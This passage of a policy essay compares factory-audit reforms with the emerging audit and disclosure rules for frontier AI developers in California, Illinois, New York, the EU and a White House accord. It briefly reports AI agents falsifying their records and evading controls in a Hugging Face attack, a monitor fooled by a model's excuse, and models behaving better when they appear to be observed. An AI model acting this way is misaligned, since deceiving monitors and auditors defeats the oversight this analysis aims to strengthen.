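| 6 | Binding arbitration, independent engineers and help with the cost of repairs | Individual cases | No controlled comparison |

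The order of the middle rows is debatable. The fourth row ranks above publication because two large sets of audit records broadly agree, and because those studies measured what auditors found, which reflects accuracy more directly than a change in compliance does. But some of the effects in that row are small.

The Accord's features come last only because nobody has compared similar factories with and without them. They may well be among the most effective. An independent engineer is better placed than any social auditor to notice a weak column, however the auditor is paid. A buyer that has agreed to arbitration also can't quietly ignore the engineer's findings.

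Unlike the first row, the second and third carry the risk that a factory will respond to a threat by hiding its faults. A buyer should therefore make its audits harder to deceive before it raises the penalty for failing them. Gujarat had had penalties for years, but they achieved little while auditors could make up the readings.

If a buyer or regulator could adopt only one part of the Gujarat system, backchecks seem the best choice, although the trial did not test them alone. Without backchecks, neither could pay auditors for accuracy or disqualify an inaccurate auditor on solid evidence. Backchecks needn't be expensive, since the engineers repeated only one reading in five. They would also let readers estimate the auditors' detection rate.

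## The external checks AI developers now face

None of the American laws and agreements on AI developers' safety reports requires a backcheck, and only one of the laws requires an audit. Most of them require developers to publish more about themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's commentary, contrasts the disclosure required by California, New York and parts of the EU's AI Act with the independent verification that Illinois has added.

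| Scheme | Status in early December 2026 | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not required |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted in 2026 | Standards and a register for auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | Every year from January 2028 |
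| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted; orders a study | Could lead to licences for auditors |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act in force; code voluntary | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Auditor to be hired by 31 December |

### California: publish a framework and follow it

California passed SB 53 a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires these large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how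 far outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. Readers of factory audits have no such protection. When Than T.'s supervisor cut more than half of her findings, a reader would have had no way to tell from the report that anything was missing.

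SB 53 can get developers to report a larger share of the safety problems they know about, but it gives them little reason to look for more. It bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Anthropic did not find a January break-in until August, and for a developer that never searched its records, the 15 days would never begin.

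The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Most of its categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the attack on Hugging Face apparently caused none of these. The attack would qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, the deception had occurred outside a test designed to provoke it, and it had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR found falsified passages in the agents' records, but lawyers could argue about whether the attack met the other conditions.

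SB 53 covers models that a developer uses only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. This matters because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release. The summaries and incident reports are confidential, but from 2027 the public will get a yearly overview of incidents with the names removed.

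A large developer that breaks the law, including by failing to follow its own framework, faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to impose it. Even the smallest company in this category takes in more than that in a day. A fine this size is unlikely to determine whether a developer delays a major release, though the publicity from a lawsuit might.

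The provisions for staff are stronger. A large developer must give anyone who uses its anonymous channel a monthly update on the investigation, and must share the reports every quarter with its directors, except any director a report accuses. If an employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. But the channel is for specific and substantial dangers of catastrophe, or for breaches of the law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. An employee with such concerns might not have known whether the law protected her.

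California calls its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the idea is to let developers design their own precautions, collect evidence on how well these work, and use it to write better rules later. That is a reasonable way to regulate a technology that changes quickly, but so far the law relies much more on trusting developers than on checking what they say. The paper concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models.

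The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two further laws meant to support external checks. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers' safety claims. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering an AI audit. The Coalition, an advocacy group that testified for the measures, does not mention any duty to hire one of these auditors.

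### Illinois, New York and Virginia

Illinois is the first state to require an audit. Its legislature passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), despite the Trump administration's opposition to such state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the act follows the same template as the laws in California and New York. The audit is the main addition, and according to Latham & Watkins, neither of those states requires one.

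From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with Illinois's AI safety law and assess its internal controls. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation, and make recommendations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

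The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and, according to Greenberg Traurig, be free from financial conflicts. But the developer selects the auditor and presumably pays the fee, which is itself an obvious financial conflict. A developer that disliked its first audit could apparently hire a different auditor for the second.

Illinois could fix part of this fairly easily. The act already allows the emergency agency to charge large developers a share of its administrative costs. If the legislature let the agency collect audit fees in the same way, it could assign the auditors itself and pay them from a common pool, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

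Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires a real one. A trial could help, because a developer that finds a gap in 2027 has time to close it. But it could also teach the developer what auditors look at, as consultants do when they prepare factories for inspection. Outsiders won't be able to tell which of these happened unless the developer publishes the trial results.

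Like SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act relies on developers' own disclosures, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois will use the same deadline. Virginia does not yet license AI auditors, but HB 797 requires a legislative commission to recommend how the state might do so. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

### The European Union

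The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they meet the Act's requirements. In the Code's chapter on safety and security, signatories promise to write a safety framework, send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, and bring in independent evaluators. The developer chooses these evaluators, and may do without them if it can't find anyone qualified or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

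The code carries no fines, but under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed a two-page accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company should set up:

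- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The last layer improves on a factory audit, in which the auditor typically presents the findings to the managers who run the site. Under the accord, an auditor could still report the findings to the directors if the company's managers disliked them.

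The accord is voluntary. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it, and that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". In October, Trump's AI task force took a harsher tone, telling developers to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

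In early December, the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold the board committee's first meeting. No date has been set for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor has examined anything.

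The order of these steps is also awkward, because the auditor arrives a month before the standards are due and may be asked to help write them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm's objectivity is doubtful if it reviews controls it helped design. She also points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what counts as independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different quality.

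No Chinese or European developer signed the accord. The non-signatories include Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, all near the bottom of the Future of Life Institute's index.

The federal government also tests models itself. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the June order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before a release. Earlier drafts set 90 days. The White House later wrote a framework for evaluating models but kept it private. Fortune (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who objected to "secret, voluntary rules".

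The same government can impose much heavier consequences than a fine. In June it placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. Gap similarly threatened to stop ordering from factories, but its suppliers knew which grade would put their orders at risk. Nobody has published the standard for AI models, so developers can't prepare for it and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it equally to every company.

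### A proposal for deeper audits

In a January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues described what a serious audit of an AI developer would require. Their four AI Assurance Levels show how much the auditor had to rely on the company's own statements.

At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about one particular system. This was the highest level reached in practice when they wrote, and they recommend it as the minimum for every frontier developer. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. They want the leading developers to reach this level soon. At levels 3 and 4, the auditor takes less and less for granted, and at level 4 she can rule out significant deception. Nobody yet knows how to do this, so they call for research and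 pilot projects.

Auditors need more access at higher levels. The access Brundage and colleagues list includes a model's internal workings, how the company trained it, how the company divides its computing power, records of decisions, and interviews with staff. Records of computing power could help an auditor discover a large training run that the company had not mentioned, much as a factory's electricity bill might reveal an undeclared night shift.

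They argue that auditors should examine the organisation as well as the model, because risk arises from software, hardware and management together, and because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it. The Hugging Face attack, six months later, is a good example. Testing the products OpenAI was selling could not have revealed the weak sandbox, or that on-call staff let the tests continue after an alert. An auditor with access to the alert log and the on-call staff might have discovered both.

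Auditing only the organisation has the opposite weakness. Illinois and the White House accord both call for auditors to examine internal controls, but the published summaries don't require auditors to test a model. A developer could staff its monitoring team well, set clear procedures and respond promptly to every alert, yet use a monitor that misses the worst behaviour. One of Anthropic's new monitors missed a known break-in because it accepted the model's excuse. Wijen's account of decoupling predicts this kind of failure.

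### How the schemes compare

Raji and colleagues compare audit systems by their scope, the auditor's independence, the auditor's access and legal protection, professional standards, and what happens after the audit. The next table breaks these down further. A tick marks a provision similar to one that worked in factories, and a cross marks an arrangement that failed there. Cells without a mark either have no close match in factory audits or have one for which the evidence is too weak. New York's law is close enough to California's to share its column.

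| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | No audit required | The developer ✗ | The developer ✗ | Not settled; standard terms to stop developers shopping for a lenient auditor |
| Who pays | No audit required | The developer, presumably ✗ | The developer, presumably ✗ | Not settled; alternatives to payment by the developer |
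| Who checks the auditor | No audit required | Nobody named ✗ | Nobody named ✗ | A supervisory body that can withdraw accreditation |
| Notice | No audit required | Yearly, so expected | Not specified | Regular audits, reviews after major changes, continuous monitoring |
| Access | Summaries for a state office | Rules in the act | Not specified | Model internals, records and staff ✓ |
| Scope | The developer's own framework | The act, the framework and internal controls | Internal controls | Models, hardware and management ✓ |
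| Publication | Framework and test summaries ✓ | Redacted audit report and summary ✓ | No requirement reported ✗ | Summary or redacted report ✓ |
| Staff channels | Anonymous channel and legal protection ✓ | Anonymous channel and legal protection ✓ | None reported | Auditors interview staff |
| Consequence of a bad finding | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Board committee follows up; no penalty ✗ | Could affect insurance and government contracts ✓ |

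The crosses in the first three rows are the most serious because the Gujarat reform changed these features. No scheme in the table has adopted random assignment, a common pool, backchecks or pay for accuracy. The closest factory parallel to the two schemes that call for an audit is Gujarat before the reform, when plants chose and paid their own auditors.

Illinois's auditors will probably do better than that, because the few companies they audit are too well known to switch auditors unnoticed, and the attorney general will see each report. But neither safeguard would reveal problems that an auditor missed.

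A supervisory body for auditors gets no tick for a similar reason. Brundage and colleagues have in mind a body like the American regulator of financial auditors, with the power to take away an auditor's accreditation. The pollution board in Gujarat had a similar power, which achieved little without backchecks. California's register of auditors will also achieve little if nobody rechecks their work. Brundage and colleagues also want companies and philanthropists to fund public assessments of how good the audits are, and that money could pay for backchecks.

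The ticks for publication and staff channels need qualifying. In Cambodia, publishing results improved compliance on the published issues by only a few percentage points, and did not improve it at the worst factories. Developers run the anonymous channels that California and Illinois require, whereas outsiders ran the surveys and telephone interviews that got garment workers to talk about harassment. Staff interviews carry the same risk for an AI auditor as for a factory auditor if managers can see who is being interviewed.

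Insurance and procurement may be the most practical way to give a bad finding consequences. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy, especially for health and defence, and to require developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. A developer that failed an audit could lose a contract, as a factory loses an order. The Gap study suggests this would change behaviour, but a heavier penalty could also encourage developers to hide problems, as in factories.

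### Secrecy and capture

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Criminals could use a stolen copy of a model without safeguards, and a full account of a weakness could help someone exploit it. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers who test their defences. They suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive files on site under a strict agreement, and using AI to summarise material that nobody outside may read, although AI readers were often unreliable in METR's work at OpenAI.

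In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He offered evaluators at Anthropic access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. The company could redact secrets but could not remove a finding just for being unfavourable.

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* collects objections to this plan. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks that a company which reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, because no security-conscious company could let an auditor publish without limits. It matters more who decides whether a redaction is justified. If the company decides, readers have to take its word that it followed the ban on removing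 bad news. METR's terms at OpenAI offer a partial solution, since METR could tell readers whether the company had removed anything important without disclosing it.

Chiodo also fears that evaluators who work in a developer's offices and socialise with its staff will find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Factory records give this concern some support, since auditors who returned to a factory found fewer new violations than different auditors from the same firm. But Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless as none, and an evaluator who visits for only six days may never learn whom to ask.

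Rotating evaluators is probably the best compromise. An evaluator could stay long enough to understand the company and then hand over to someone from another organisation, whose findings would also be a check on hers.

### Whether there are enough auditors

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because a role with no counterpart can't be audited. If each of the six companies in the accord needed a team of 30, they would need 180 specialists in total. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the most urgent challenges is to increase the supply of auditors quickly without lowering their quality. The companies have to find their auditors within weeks, before California has set its standards.

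Many of those specialists also move between the companies and the bodies that judge them. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the California office that receives developers' incident reports. Nothing suggests that they acted improperly, and an office judging incident reports needs staff who understand them. But auditors who hope to work for a developer later have a reason to be lenient with it.

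Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and AI developers, in either direction. These would make auditors more independent but would also shrink an already small pool of them, at least for a few years. Their other suggestions would enlarge the pool. Several organisations could share one audit, each covering what it knows best, and an accreditation programme could certify people in a single specialty, so that an expert in securing data centres wouldn't also need to understand biological weapons.

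AI developers should still be audited when auditors are scarce, but the auditors' time should be used well. A second team could redo a fifth of an AI auditor's tests, the same share that engineers repeated in Gujarat. This would cost much less than a second full audit and would show how often the auditor had been wrong.

### Standards that age quickly

Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but according to Krywko there are no agreed standards for AI. Raji and colleagues found that nearly all the audit programmes they surveyed in other fields had specific standards defining their scope. The first Illinois auditors may have to choose their own standards, and developers could prefer the auditors who choose the easiest ones.

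Any detailed standard could be out of date within a year. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety framework in 2026, so an annual auditor would have to state which version the audit covered. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and automated monitoring would continue between reviews. By comparison, Sedex treats a factory audit as current for 24 months, even if the factory has changed.

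AI models may behave differently for an auditor than for the public, a difficulty that no factory standard had to address. In August, researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. An auditor who logs in under her own name may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does, so a standard should require her to run some tests under ordinary accounts.

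Chiodo would go further and sample models' behavior when they don't detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, the head of Transluce, replies that random samples of real use can't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor needs sampling to catch models that behave differently when observed, and advance testing to find new problems before they occur in real use.

### Auditing against weak rules

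An auditor in Illinois will check a developer against a framework the developer wrote. The act lists topics the framework must cover, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but lets the developer decide where to set them. A developer with vague thresholds could receive a clean report every year, and that report would look more impressive than a self-assessment because an outsider had signed it.

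This could make readers worse off. A reader may rightly give little weight to a developer's own statement that it followed its framework. If an auditor confirms the statement, the reader learns something about the company's honesty but nothing about whether the framework is any good. If he takes the audit as proof that the models are safe, he makes the same mistake as a buyer who took TÜV Rheinland's remark about "good construction quality" at Rana Plaza for an engineer's opinion.

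Defenders of the state laws can fairly answer that people can at least criticize a published framework, and that an audit makes it harder for a developer to ignore its own rules, as xAI did with its limit on lying. Regulators can also use the audit reports to write better rules, but only if the reports describe the framework's weaknesses as well as the company's compliance. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors compare a company with industry best practice as well as with its own policies, and choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. Illinois could adopt this without writing technical standards, by requiring each auditor to state what the framework leaves out.

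### Who gains from stricter audits

Many of the people calling for more rigorous audits would benefit from them. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and she recommends minimum qualifications, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. Such rules would probably bring her firm business and keep out some cheaper competitors. The law firms that explain the new statutes also advise clients on complying with them, and Levi and colleagues' memorandum carries a notice that it is considered advertising. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and a company that insures AI systems, all of which could gain work or influence if audits became normal.

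They can be right despite their interest. Other accounts of the accord support Desai's complaint that it leaves independence undefined, and Short and colleagues' factory data give reason to worry about that omission. Her advice deserves more caution where it favours her profession and has little evidence behind it. In factories, extra training did help auditors find more violations, but accredited certifiers approved Ali Enterprises three weeks before the fire. Assurance firms also have little reason to recommend random assignment and backchecks, the reform with the best evidence behind it. Random assignment would stop them from competing for clients, and backchecks would show which firms had missed something.
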